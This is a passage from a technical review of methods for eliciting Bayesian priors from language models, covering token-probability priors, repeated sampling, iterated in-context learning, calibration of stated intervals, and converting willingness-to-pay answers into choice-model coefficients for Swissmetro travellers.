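so probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 give a score of 1.10. The average score over ten phrasings becomes the prior mean of the coefficient, and the spread of the scores sets its variance. Nothing is random, so the same sentences always produce the same prior.

Rezaeimanesh and Ghassemi removed whole groups of people or ranges of values from the training data, then tested on the full population. LoID beat a standard normal prior on 11 of 15 datasets. On private records of head and neck cancer, LoID raised the probability of ranking a patient whose cancer returned above one whose cancer did not, from 0.57 to 0.70.

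LoID won on nine of the ten yes-or-no outcomes but only two of the five numerical ones. A likely reason is that its score is a log-odds, which is also the unit of a logistic regression coefficient, whereas a coefficient for predicting the number of bicycles hired has to be in bicycles. Even with yes-or-no outcomes, the score measures how strongly the model favours a word, not the size of an effect. A model could be certain that higher fares put travellers off, for example, but that certainty would not show how much one franc matters. The one yes-or-no task on which LoID failed was predicting how a bank's customers responded to marketing, which was also the task closest to preference inference.

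Gong and Castro Fernandez's *logit-based calibrated prior* keeps the magnitude. Their prompt asks for one number, the correlation between two described variables. A program collects the most probable tokens at each position in the answer, assembles them into every valid number between −1 and 1, and multiplies the token probabilities to get a probability for each number. This leaves a set of spikes, which the program smooths into a continuous density:

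$$f(r) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j p_j\, \mathcal{N}(r \mid r_j, \sigma^2), \qquad -1 \le r \le 1$$

Here $r_j$ is a possible answer, $p_j$ is its probability, and $Z$ makes the total equal one. Gong and Castro Fernandez set the width $\sigma$ to 0.4 themselves instead of getting it from the model. They chose this value because it gave the highest likelihood to 300 correlations whose true values they knew.

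The tuned prior's 95% intervals contained 89% of the true correlations, compared with 60% when a standard smoothing rule set the width and 49% for the normal priors that GPT-4o stated outright. The raw token probabilities were therefore also far too narrow, and tuning on known answers corrected them, much as Cooke's calibration questions expose overconfident experts. Any change of model, prompt or type of quantity requires new tuning. To tune a prior for the value of travel time, an analyst would need travellers whose values were already known. With enough of them, the analyst could fit a hierarchical Bayes prior directly.

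Both methods need access to token probabilities, which some commercial providers withhold. Domke points out that when a model reasons in words before answering, the probabilities at the end of one passage of reasoning are not the model's overall probabilities, because the same answer can follow many different passages.

### What repeated sampling measures

Without token probabilities, the obvious substitute is to ask the same question many times and treat the spread of answers as the prior. The spread depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. If the model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software picks it with probability

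$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose we ask a model how many francs a commuter would pay to save an hour, and it gives "40" a probability of 0.9 and "30" a probability of 0.1.

| Temperature | Share of answers that are 40 | Standard deviation of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 francs |
| 1 | 90% | 3.0 francs |
| 2 | 75% | 4.3 francs |

The commuters are the same in every row. The spread measures variation in *decoding*, the process of picking tokens, so an analyst can change the spread at will. A temperature of 1 at least reproduces the model's own probabilities, but those are probabilities of which number comes next in the text. If the training data repeat a mistaken figure often enough, the model will consistently give that figure.

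Raising the temperature may not make a model's responses more varied. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and models interpret sentences, and found that the models' responses stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. It describes the variation between runs as noise around one fixed judgement, whereas variation between people reflects real differences in interpretation. A prior for an unknown traveller has to cover the differences between people.

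*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) makes a reasonable case that the spread is still useful, because widely scattered answers show that the model has no stable answer to give. But tightly clustered answers don't show that the answer is right. Zou and Liu averaged up to 20 draws from the small Gemini model and got no closer to the true coefficients than with one. Errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across paraphrased prompts, and nearly as high between models from two companies. If $K$ answers have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$ between each pair, their average is worth

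$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.95, 100 answers are worth 1.05.

How an analyst pools the answers therefore matters. The *logarithmic pool*, a standard formula, multiplies the distributions together as if each were separate evidence. It would turn a hundred identical normal priors with a standard deviation of 5 francs into one with a standard deviation of 0.5, while AutoElicit's mixture would keep the standard deviation at 5. Zou and Liu show that when the answers share an error, adding more of them makes the logarithmic pool converge on the wrong value, and the chance that its intervals contain the true value falls towards zero.

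### Chaining the model's inferences

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) adapts a method that psychologists use to uncover people's assumptions. The method samples from a model's implicit prior through repeated predictions about individual cases, without asking for a distribution. To find GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, Zhu and Griffiths gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If the answer was 80, they picked a random age between 1 and 80 and asked about another man of that age. They ran 100 such chains for 12 steps each, at a temperature of 1, and took the final answers as samples from the prior.

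To see why this could work, write $h$ for the lifespan and $d$ for the age in the prompt. Assume that each answer is a random draw from the posterior $p(h \mid d)$, and that the program draws the next age from the likelihood $p(d \mid h)$ that this posterior uses. If the current answer already follows the prior $p(h)$, the next age follows $p(d)$, and the next answer $h'$ has the distribution

$$\int p(h' \mid d)\, p(d)\, \mathrm{d}d = p(h')$$

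Each step therefore leaves the prior unchanged. If every answer can eventually lead to every other, no other distribution has this property, and the chain approaches the prior from any starting point. This procedure is a form of *Gibbs sampling*, a standard way of drawing from distributions that are hard to sample directly.

In the example of the two invented travellers, suppose the model's implicit prior is 0.8 for the time-minded traveller and 0.2 for the cost-minded one. At each step, the program simulates a trip by the current traveller, and the model samples a type from its posterior given that trip. The sampled type makes the next trip. The model samples the time-minded type with probability 0.5 after a car trip and 0.94 after a train trip. A chain that starts with the cost-minded traveller has a 0.59 probability of being at the time-minded one after one step, 0.74 after two and 0.79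 after three. For a chain that starts with the time-minded traveller, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.81 and 0.80. Both chains approach the prior of 0.8, although the model is never prompted for it.

Zhu and Griffiths compared GPT-4's priors with human ones for six everyday quantities, including film running times and cake baking times, and found that the peaks matched. They compared the curves by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs. There is little evidence that the recovered priors predict GPT-4's other answers, which is a stricter test. For judgements about how strongly a protein switches a gene on, a Bayesian model had a typical error of 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with a uniform prior. For proteins that switch a gene off, the error was 0.27 with the recovered prior and 0.26 with the uniform one.

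The method fails if the model gives its best guess instead of a random draw, so *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) separates stochastic from deterministic answers. If the prior on the time-minded traveller were 0.9, that type would remain the more probable one even after a car trip. A model that always named the more probable type would then name the time-minded one every time, and the chain would give it a probability of 1 instead of 0.9. Convergence also doesn't prove that the chain has found a prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) shows, for a related procedure, that a chain of model outputs settles on a single distribution whenever every output is possible. That distribution matches what the model would generate in one pass only if the model's separate conditional answers are compatible with one another.

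*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) estimates a prior from the log-probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed set of answers across many prompts. It treats each log-probability as the sum of a prior shared by all the prompts, the evidence in that prompt, and noise. This method doesn't need the chain or assume that the model follows Bayes' rule. In one test, small models were asked which of 26 alphabet shifts had produced strings of random letters. The strings contained no evidence for any shift, yet each model had its own preferences. The analyst has to specify how much evidence each prompt contains, which is easy for random letters and much harder for a description of a person.

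### Stated priors and actual predictions

A model can state one prior and make predictions that imply another. Capstick and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-3.5-turbo 25 random sets of feature values and asking it to predict the outcomes as a linear model would, with no labelled examples. They fitted a regression to the predictions and took its coefficients as one sample from the prior implicit in them. Five repetitions for each of the 100 prompts gave 500 samples. They compared these with the stated prior using the *energy statistic*

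$$H = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert}{2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert}$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one distribution and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and can be at most 1. The values were 0.39 for urinary infections, 0.38 for diabetes, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.18 for heart disease and 0.15 for hypothyroidism, so the two priors differed in every case.

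The implicit priors were often centred near zero and carried less information. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has the relevant knowledge but fails to use it when predicting. This is plausible, since GPT-3.5-turbo predicted poorly even when the prompt contained the exact equation, and tended not to give negative answers. The researchers also tested whether 25 labelled examples changed its predictions as Bayes' rule requires. The change was approximately correct for diabetes but not for heart disease. For breast cancer and hypothyroidism, the predictions stopped being linear, so a comparison would have meant little.

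These results come from one old model, and current models may be more consistent. The results still favour taking only the prior from the language model and doing the updating with ordinary statistical software. They also count against iterated in-context learning, which relies on the model to update correctly at every step.

### SHELF's steps and their counterparts

None of these techniques is a full elicitation as SHELF's designers intended it. Some of SHELF's steps are easy to use with a language model, but others can't be used at all.

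| SHELF step | Nearest equivalent with a language model | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Exact definition of the quantity | Definition in the prompt | Close, but nobody checks how the model interprets it |
| Evidence dossier | Documents in the prompt | Close |
| Training and practice question | Worked examples in the prompt | Partial |
| Private judgements | Separate sessions | Separate but not independent |
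| Discussion | Several personas exchanging answers | Weak |
| Impartial observer's view | Averaging formula | None |
| Feedback and revision | Software reports what the prior implies and asks again | Close, but AutoElicit, LoID and the calibrated prior omit it |
| Written record | Saved prompts and answers | Better than the original |

A regression coefficient is the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, but Zou and Liu found that models tend to report the effect of each feature on its own. On Californian housing data, this mistake accounted for 97% of the squared error in the elicited coefficients, and rewording the prompt didn't fix it. A facilitator could correct an expert who made the same mistake, but prompting is closer to elicitation by post or email, which, as *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* points out, leaves experts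 with little help during the exercise.

Giving a language model relevant evidence is simple. When Capstick and colleagues added three sentences about known signs of urinary infection, such as waking more at night, the priors on the coefficients for those signs moved in the right direction. Letting the model find its own evidence is less reliable. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), web search helped some models modestly and made the already accurate ones worse.

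Prompting a language model can reproduce only the form of SHELF's private judgement step. SHELF collects judgements separately because an epidemiologist and a director of public health have read different things and make different mistakes. Sending a hundred paraphrases of a question to one model is more like asking the same epidemiologist a hundred times in different words. The answers don't replace a panel of experts, but they are useful for showing how sensitive the model is to wording.

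*Scalable Delphi* (2026) comes closest to a group. It gives each of several agents an expert *persona*, a description of someone the model is told to answer as, and another agent mediates between rounds of estimates. A persona may lead the model to consider something it would miss with a plain prompt, but it can't add facts the model lacks. Using models from different companies might help more. When Zou and Liu removed the error that came from reporting each feature's effect on its own, the correlations between different models' errors fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. They could do this only because they knew the true coefficients, and they did not compare two leading models.

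*Scalable Delphi* points out that every input to a language model is explicit, so an analyst can repeat an elicitation with a single change, such as a different dossier or persona, and see its effect. This is an advantage over a panel of human experts, who would remember their first answers.

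## Whether models' stated uncertainty has the right width

A prior of 40 francs an hour with a standard deviation of 3 may have the wrong centre, and its width may understate how far off the centre is likely to be. The second error is easier to overlook and often more harmful, because the width determines how much weight the prior gets relative to a person's own answers.

### Measuring width

*Interval coverage* is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. For $n$ quantities with true values $y_i$ and intervals from $l_i$ to $u_i$,

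$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{number of intervals with } l_i \le y_i \le u_i}{n}$$

If 95% intervals have coverage well below 0.95, their source is overconfident. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a source can have correct coverage at one level and be miscalibrated at others. Coverage also doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. A source could get coverage of exactly 0.95 by giving absurdly wide intervals for 19 quantities and an absurdly narrow one for the twentieth.

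The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecaster gives to values up to $x$, and $y$ is the true value,

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. The score is in the units of the quantity itself, and lower is better. For a forecast that consists of a single number, it equals the absolute error. It penalises distributions that are too narrow as well as those that are too wide.

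An error of 10 francs may be good or bad depending on what else is available, so neither measure shows whether a prior is worth having. The *error ratio* is the prior's average error divided by the average error of an estimate from a small real sample, usually five records. A ratio below one means that the prior was more accurate, on average, than the estimate from the sample.

### A good centre with a harmful width

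Suppose a new traveller would pay 50 francs to save an hour, and a model's prior is centred on 40, a decent guess about a stranger. Suppose also that the assistant can observe the traveller's value directly, with noise that has a standard deviation of 20 francs per observation. Real choices carry less information than this. The table compares three prior widths with the same centre.

| Standard deviation of the prior | 95% interval | CRPS | Typical error after 5 observations | After 20 |
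|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 francs | 34 to 46 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 francs | 20 to 60 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 40 francs | −38 to 118 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| No prior | | | 8.9 | 4.5 |

With a standard deviation of 10, the prior helps throughout. With a standard deviation of 3, it does slightly worse than no prior after five observations and much worse after 20. The typical errors come from a standard formula that Zou and Liu set out. If the centre is off by $\delta$, the prior has standard deviation $\tau$ and each observation has standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error after $n$ observations is

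$$\frac{\sigma^4\delta^2 + n\sigma^2\tau^4}{(\sigma^2 + n\tau^2)^2}$$

Without a prior, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$. A prior reduces this error at every sample size if $\delta^2 \le 2\tau^2$, meaning its centre is off by at most about 1.4 of its standard deviations. Otherwise it helps only up to $n = \sigma^2/(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2)$, which is 4.9 observations for the narrow prior here. A model's prior can therefore be useful even when its centre is poor, provided its width reflects how far off the centre may be.

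### OpenEstimate

In *OpenEstimate*, the most direct test of language-model priors, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) computed 178 averages and proportions from three large datasets, so that the values were known but no model could simply have memorised them. Of these, 43 cover jobs and salaries (from Glassdoor), 61 cover company finance (from PitchBook) and 74 cover health (from NHANES, an American survey). A few describe a whole dataset, but most describe a randomly chosen subgroup defined by up to three conditions. One example is the average weight of adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

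Renda and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, but dropped the smaller Llama from the main analysis because it kept misreading units. For each quantity, each model chose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gave its parameters. They compared these distributions with an estimate that started from a nearly flat prior and used five records drawn from the right subgroup.

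On average, the models' priors were about as informative as five records. The table gives results for o4-mini, one of the best models. "Prior wins" is the share of quantities for which the prior alone came closer to the truth than an estimate from real records. "Posterior wins" is the share for which combining the prior with the records came closer than combining a flat prior with the same records.

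| | Prior wins against 5 records | Against 30 | Posterior wins with 5 records | With 30 | CRPS relative to 5 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 37% | 9% | 71% | 71% | 2.42 |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% | 70% | 82% | 1.01 |
| Health | 74% | 38% | 70% | 50% | 1.17 |

The salary results are the most encouraging for using the model as a prior. The model's guess alone was usually less accurate than an estimate from five job postings, yet adding it to the postings improved the estimate 71% of the time. A prior can be useful without being more accurate than the data, though the baseline here was a nearly flat prior, which is easy to improve on. In finance, oddly, estimates from 30 records were more accurate than the model's no more often than estimates from five were, probably because the model's estimates were either very good or very bad, with few in between.

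The models' distributions were too narrow for company finance and tended to be too wide for salaries. In a normal distribution of the right width, 80% of true values should lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. For company finance, it took three standard deviations to cover 80%, even with the best models. The priors were also too high in all three domains, with more than a quarter of true values falling in the lowest quarter of the distribution.

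A model with badly scaled widths would still be useful if it gave wider distributions when it was more likely to be wrong, because an analyst could multiply all the widths by one factor to correct them. Renda and colleagues checked this by correlating each model's standard deviations with its errors. The standard deviations tracked the errors well for health but unreliably for salaries and finance, so a single factor would leave many priors there too narrow and others too wide.

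### Coverage when models state intervals

Other researchers have asked models directly for intervals. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* asked 11 models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, and no model's 95% intervals contained the truth more than 44% of the time. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used Fermi problems, which ask for order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. On average across GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time.

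| Quantities | Model | Level requested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi problems | GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 63% |
| Fermi problems | GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 59% |
| Fermi problems | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 64% |
| Population statistics | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 10% |
| Population statistics | GPT-5.2 | 95% | 20% |
| Population statistics | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 43% |

The first three rows are the most informative, because coverage did not improve when the prompt asked for more certainty. Epstein and colleagues propose that this results from a "perception tunnel", in which a model has a reasonable distribution but answers from a random slice of it, containing a share $\beta$ of the probability, as if the slice were the whole. Coverage should then be $\beta$ times the requested level. With $\beta = 0.65$, that gives 59%, 62% and 64%, which is close to the observed figures. But the figures are equally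 consistent with the model giving much the same interval whatever percentage is in the prompt. O'Hagan's Heathrow experiment showed that people do something similar.

The very low coverage on population statistics may also arise because the models reported sampling error instead of their own uncertainty. At least some of the prompts asked for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", which is how published surveys report their results. A survey's interval covers only sampling error and can be very narrow. GPT-4o's tendency to give correlations a standard deviation of 0.1 looks like the same confusion. If so, part of the apparent overconfidence comes from intervals that are correct for sampling error, but they will still mislead an analyst who uses them as priors.

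In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, raising the reasoning effort made intervals somewhat wider but didn't significantly improve coverage. Model size mattered more, as the results for the two Claude models show.

### Moderate and weak priors

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, let models choose how wide to make their priors. They asked Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o-mini for at least two sets of normal priors on regression coefficients, one moderately informative and one weak. The prompt required a justification for every number and a percentage for how strongly the model favoured each set. One regression predicted heart disease from six measurements, such as age and cholesterol, and the other predicted the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients.

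The moderate priors had the right sign for every coefficient, and for heart disease all three models favoured the moderate set, by 60% or 65%. Riegler and colleagues then measured how far each prior $p$ was from $\hat p$, the distribution of the estimate from the data alone, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*

$$D = \int \hat p(\theta)\ln\frac{\hat p(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

This becomes large when a prior gives almost no probability to values that the data support. The table shows averages over the coefficients, and lower is better.

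| | Heart disease, moderate | Heart disease, weak | Concrete, moderate | Concrete, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 2.38 | 4.19 | 22.50 | 3.73 |

The moderate set was worse in three of the six comparisons, and by larger margins than when it was better. For example, ChatGPT-4o-mini's moderate priors for concrete were so narrow that one coefficient scored 68. On heart disease, Claude and Gemini favored the worse of their two sets, so asking a model which of its priors to trust seems a poor safeguard.

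Riegler and colleagues also call some of the weak priors unnecessarily vague, but their measure is unfair here because it gives the best possible score to a prior as narrow as the estimate from the full dataset. Nobody should be that sure before seeing data. The heart data may also be unusual, since 46% of the patients had the disease. Even allowing for both problems, a prior that nearly rules out what the data show is a poor one. None of the priors significantly improved predictions, but both datasets were large enough to outweigh almost any prior.

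### Whether imitating a protocol helps

SHELF exists partly because experts' ranges are too narrow, so an obvious remedy is to mention SHELF in the prompt. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Had enough of experts?*. An earlier study had used the chips method to ask six psychologists what effect sizes and correlations were typical in their fields. Selby and colleagues asked several models similar questions, including GPT-4, Mistral 7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They told the models to answer as an expert, as a conference of experts or as a non-expert, with and without a mention of SHELF.

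The choice of model made more difference than the role. Most models centred the standardised effect size (a difference between groups, in standard deviations) on 0.2 to 0.25, whatever the subfield, while GPT-4 centred it on about 0.5. Mistral always returned a *t* distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is almost normal. Some other models gave heavier-tailed distributions when the prompt mentioned SHELF, but also when it mentioned an expert or a conference. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. Every model except GPT-4 gave a U-shaped "bathtub" curve, like those some of GlaxoSmithKline's experts had produced by accident.

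Heavier tails are a sensible response to overconfidence, but the comparison was qualitative and had no true values to check against, so it can't show whether mentioning SHELF improves calibration.

Selby and colleagues ran two other tests, which did not involve SHELF. In one, the models gave beta priors for 25 proportions in fields such as health care and marketing, and confidence varied by model. The effective sample size, $\alpha+\beta$, was generally lower for Llama models and higher for GPT models, and Mistral occasionally set $\alpha$ at 1,000 or more, which is equivalent to having data from at least a thousand trials. In the other, the models described December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, and Selby and colleagues counted how many real observations a simple statistical model needed to predict better than the language models. In many cases it needed only two, the minimum for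 computing a standard deviation. Predictions were slightly better for large cities. The reported comparison uses squared error, which depends only on the centre of each prior, so it doesn't test whether the widths were right.

The best evidence on how to ask for a prior comes from Renda and colleagues, who compared three formats with o4-mini and GPT-4o: the distribution's parameters, a mean and standard deviation, or five percentiles including the median and quartiles. They also varied the system prompt and the temperature or reasoning effort. None of these choices substantially affected accuracy or calibration.

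This is less surprising given why the questions help people. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* says that quantiles have clear definitions, which let a facilitator check that the expert understands each step. That benefit depends on the facilitator, and a prompt doesn't include one. A model can usually define a quartile correctly and still give a bad one. The four-step question from the IDEA protocol asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the range contains the truth. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) used it to reduce overconfidence in human experts. Asking for the extremes first gives people time to think of reasons their best guess might be wrong. A model's width may instead be a conventional figure from its training text, like Mistral's 30 degrees of freedom,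 and reordering the questions doesn't supply a better one.

Imitating a panel has a similar limit. *Scalable Delphi* collects 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles from its agents and weights each agent equally. This kind of averaging adds width only where the agents disagree.

The most promising step in SHELF to use with a model is telling it what its distribution implies and asking it to revise. This step is still largely untested. Renda et al., Selby et al. and Riegler et al. all used the model's distribution without asking it to revise.

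### Models released in 2026

Most of these figures come from older models, and newer ones are better at some kinds of uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. It scored the replies with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated probability of 25% would score 0.1875. Not all recent models do this well, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than random guessing.

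More accurate models aren't always better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter open model on the same 300 questions, but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Overconfidence on hard tasks is a problem for preference inference, because predicting a stranger's tastes is hard.

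Judging confidence in a multiple-choice answer is a different skill from choosing the width of an interval, and the newest models still do badly on intervals. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on analysing invented datasets and estimating treatment effects. On both of the study's exams, the models' 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Three-quarters of the misses came from intervals that were well centred but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score on the easier exam but came fourth on the harder one, because its intervals were worse than its point estimates. The models had data and could write code to compute their intervals, so these results are only indirect evidence about priors.

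In the closest test of priors themselves, Zou and Liu asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for priors on regression coefficients. Coverage of the 95% intervals ranged from 10% to 100%, and an analyst with a new problem can't tell which end of that range to expect.

### Correcting the width

Since prompting hasn't fixed the widths, researchers adjust them afterwards. *Conformal prediction* does this using quantities whose true values are known, much like Cooke's calibration questions. In Epstein and colleagues' version, the analyst records how far each true value lies outside the model's interval (a negative number if it lies inside) and picks one of the largest distances. Extending both ends of every new interval by that distance gives the intended coverage on average, provided the new quantities resemble the old ones. For 95% coverage, the method needs at least 19 known values,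 and with exactly 19 it uses the largest distance.

The method brought coverage close to the requested level for all three of Epstein and colleagues' main models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* had similar success with a version that multiplies interval widths instead of adding to them. It reports that intervals must be two to five times as wide, but its formula applies that factor to the full width on each side of the estimate, so the corrected intervals are actually four to ten times as wide. Reading token probabilities raised the coverage of GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals on Fermi problems from 59% to 89% without using any known values.

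Zou and Liu's alternative keeps the model's centre but replaces its width with the one that makes the first observations most probable. When the centre was good, this did 0.5% to 2.5% worse than using the model's own width. When the true coefficients were random, so that no model could have guessed them, it reduced the excess log-loss relative to a standard normal prior from 0.095 to 0.023. The method limits the harm from a bad centre and loses little when the centre is good, but it needs observations, so it can't be used at a cold start.

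Nearly all these tests concern fixed quantities, such as a population average, and Renda and colleagues' prompts told models to ignore differences between individuals. A prior for one traveller has to include those differences, which usually matter more than uncertainty about the average. In the earlier example, a standard deviation of 5 francs for the average and 20 between travellers gave 20.6 for a new traveller. Dividing the first figure by four would reduce the total only to 20.0, while dividing the second by four would reduce it to 7.1. Selby and colleagues' weather test came closest to checking the spread between individuals, because days differ within a city as travellers differ within a population.

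## Stated trade-offs converted into choice-model coefficients

A choice-model coefficient has no natural units. Its size depends on whether time is in minutes or hours and on how consistently the person chooses. People seldom write about logit coefficients, but they often write about what they will pay for a faster train. Agentic-Priors, a method that Arcanjo and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore prompts a language model for amounts of money and converts them into coefficients with a formula. The model supplies only the centre of the prior, and the prior's width is the same for everyone.

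Asking a language model directly for utility weights seems to work badly. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026), a language model interviewed simulated home-seekers and then gave each feature of a home a unitless weight. A learner that started from these weights and then saw 25 comparisons ordered 48.8% of pairs of homes correctly, which is about chance. Accuracy was 60.5% when the learner started from weights the researchers wrote by hand, and 61.3% when the model was asked only to rank the features. A language model also played the home-seekers, and the handwritten weights probably suited most of them, so the size of the gap should be treated with caution.

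Choice modellers already had a similar procedure for human experts. *On determining priors for the generation of efficient stated choice experimental designs* (Bliemer and Collins, 2016) proposes a method in which the analyst ranks the levels of each attribute, balances example choices to find the trade-offs, and then assigns probabilities to sample choices to set the scale of the coefficients. Agentic-Priors gets the trade-offs from its money questions but has no equivalent of the last step and sets the scale by assumption instead.

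### From francs to coefficients

Let $a_{ik}$ be the model's answer about attribute $k$ for person $i$, such as the francs this person would pay to save an hour. The raw coefficient is

$$\beta_{ik}^{\text{raw}} = \delta_k\, c_{\text{ref}}\, \frac{a_{ik}}{u_k}$$

The factor $u_k$ converts units; for example, $u_k = 60$ converts francs per hour to francs per minute. The sign $\delta_k$ is −1 if the person is paying for less of the attribute, as with travel time, and +1 otherwise. The constant $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the utility of one franc at this stage, so the raw cost coefficient is $-c_{\text{ref}}$.

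Minutes and francs are still on different scales, so Arcanjo and colleagues divide each attribute by $s_k$, its standard deviation across all the options in the survey. To keep utility the same, they multiply the coefficient by $s_k$. They then divide every coefficient by the standard deviation of cost:

$$\beta_{ik}^{\text{norm}} = \frac{s_k\,\beta_{ik}^{\text{raw}}}{s_{\text{cost}}}, \qquad \beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_i^{\text{norm}}, \sigma^2 I)$$

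The last division makes the cost coefficient exactly $-c_{\text{ref}}$ in any currency. They set both $c_{\text{ref}}$ and $\sigma$ to 1, so a rise in cost of one standard deviation lowers utility by one unit, and every coefficient has a standard deviation of 1. The coefficients are independent of one another.

One of the datasets, on credit cards, disguises the amounts of money. For that dataset, the model rates each feature from −100 to 100, and a rating of 80 becomes a raw coefficient of 0.8.

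### One Swissmetro traveller

Suppose the model answers that a woman who commutes second class would pay 40 francs to save an hour. Arcanjo and colleagues don't print their standard deviations, so this example uses 80 minutes and 55 francs. These are in line with the travel times and car costs in EPFL's *Swissmetro* (2017), a description of the survey by the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne. (Its rail costs are no guide, because they include the full price of an annual season ticket for travellers who own one.)

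| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient | −40/60 = −0.667 per minute | −1 per franc |
| Multiply by the attribute's standard deviation | −0.667 × 80 = −53.3 | −1 × 55 = −55 |
| Divide by the standard deviation of cost | −0.97 | −1 |

Suppose she faces the choice from the start of this report, between a train that takes two hours and costs 80 francs and a car that takes three hours and costs 50. The hour saved is worth 40 francs to her and the train costs 30 more, so the train is 10 francs ahead. If the model also predicts that she would pay 10 francs more for the train than for the car at equal time and cost, the advantage is 20 francs. Dividing by 55 gives 0.36 units of utility, which the logit formula converts to a 0.59 probability of taking the train. With $c_{\text{ref}}$ set to 2, the same answers would give 0.67. The model's answers determine which option she probably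 prefers, and the researchers' constant affects only how reliably she chooses it.

For comparison, EPFL's *Swissmetro MNL* (2016) fits a logit model to the travellers' real answers and gets coefficients of −0.0128 per minute and −0.0108 per franc, which value travel time at 71 francs an hour. On the scale used here, they become −1.02 for time and −0.59 for cost. A cost coefficient of −1 is larger in magnitude than this estimate but still plausible, since a model that pools different people tends to understate how consistently each person chooses.

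With the width fixed at a standard deviation of 1, a normal prior with mean −1 puts a 16% probability on values above zero, which would mean that the traveller likes paying more. The transport economist's lognormal curve would have ruled this out. Arcanjo and colleagues wanted a prior broad enough for a few choices to move it, and a normal distribution that broad inevitably gives some probability to implausible preferences.

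### Results before the first choice

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on Swissmetro and six other datasets. One of the six records real trips from London travel diaries, and the other five are surveys in which people chose among hypothetical options: new cars in the United States, new cars in China, petrol and electric cars, six-packs of beer with environmental labels, and credit cards. They drew 100 test users at random from each dataset, set aside three of each user's choices for scoring, and revealed the others one at a time. They repeated this with five random orderings. The main language model was Qwen3-32B, an open model, which they queried once per user.

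The comparison included an uninformed prior, AutoElicit (which combines 100 priors generated by the same model), and a hierarchical Bayes prior fitted to everyone outside the test set (284 to 1,204 people). Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then log-loss. "With facts" means the method also received whatever the survey recorded about the user, such as age, income or the purpose of the trip.

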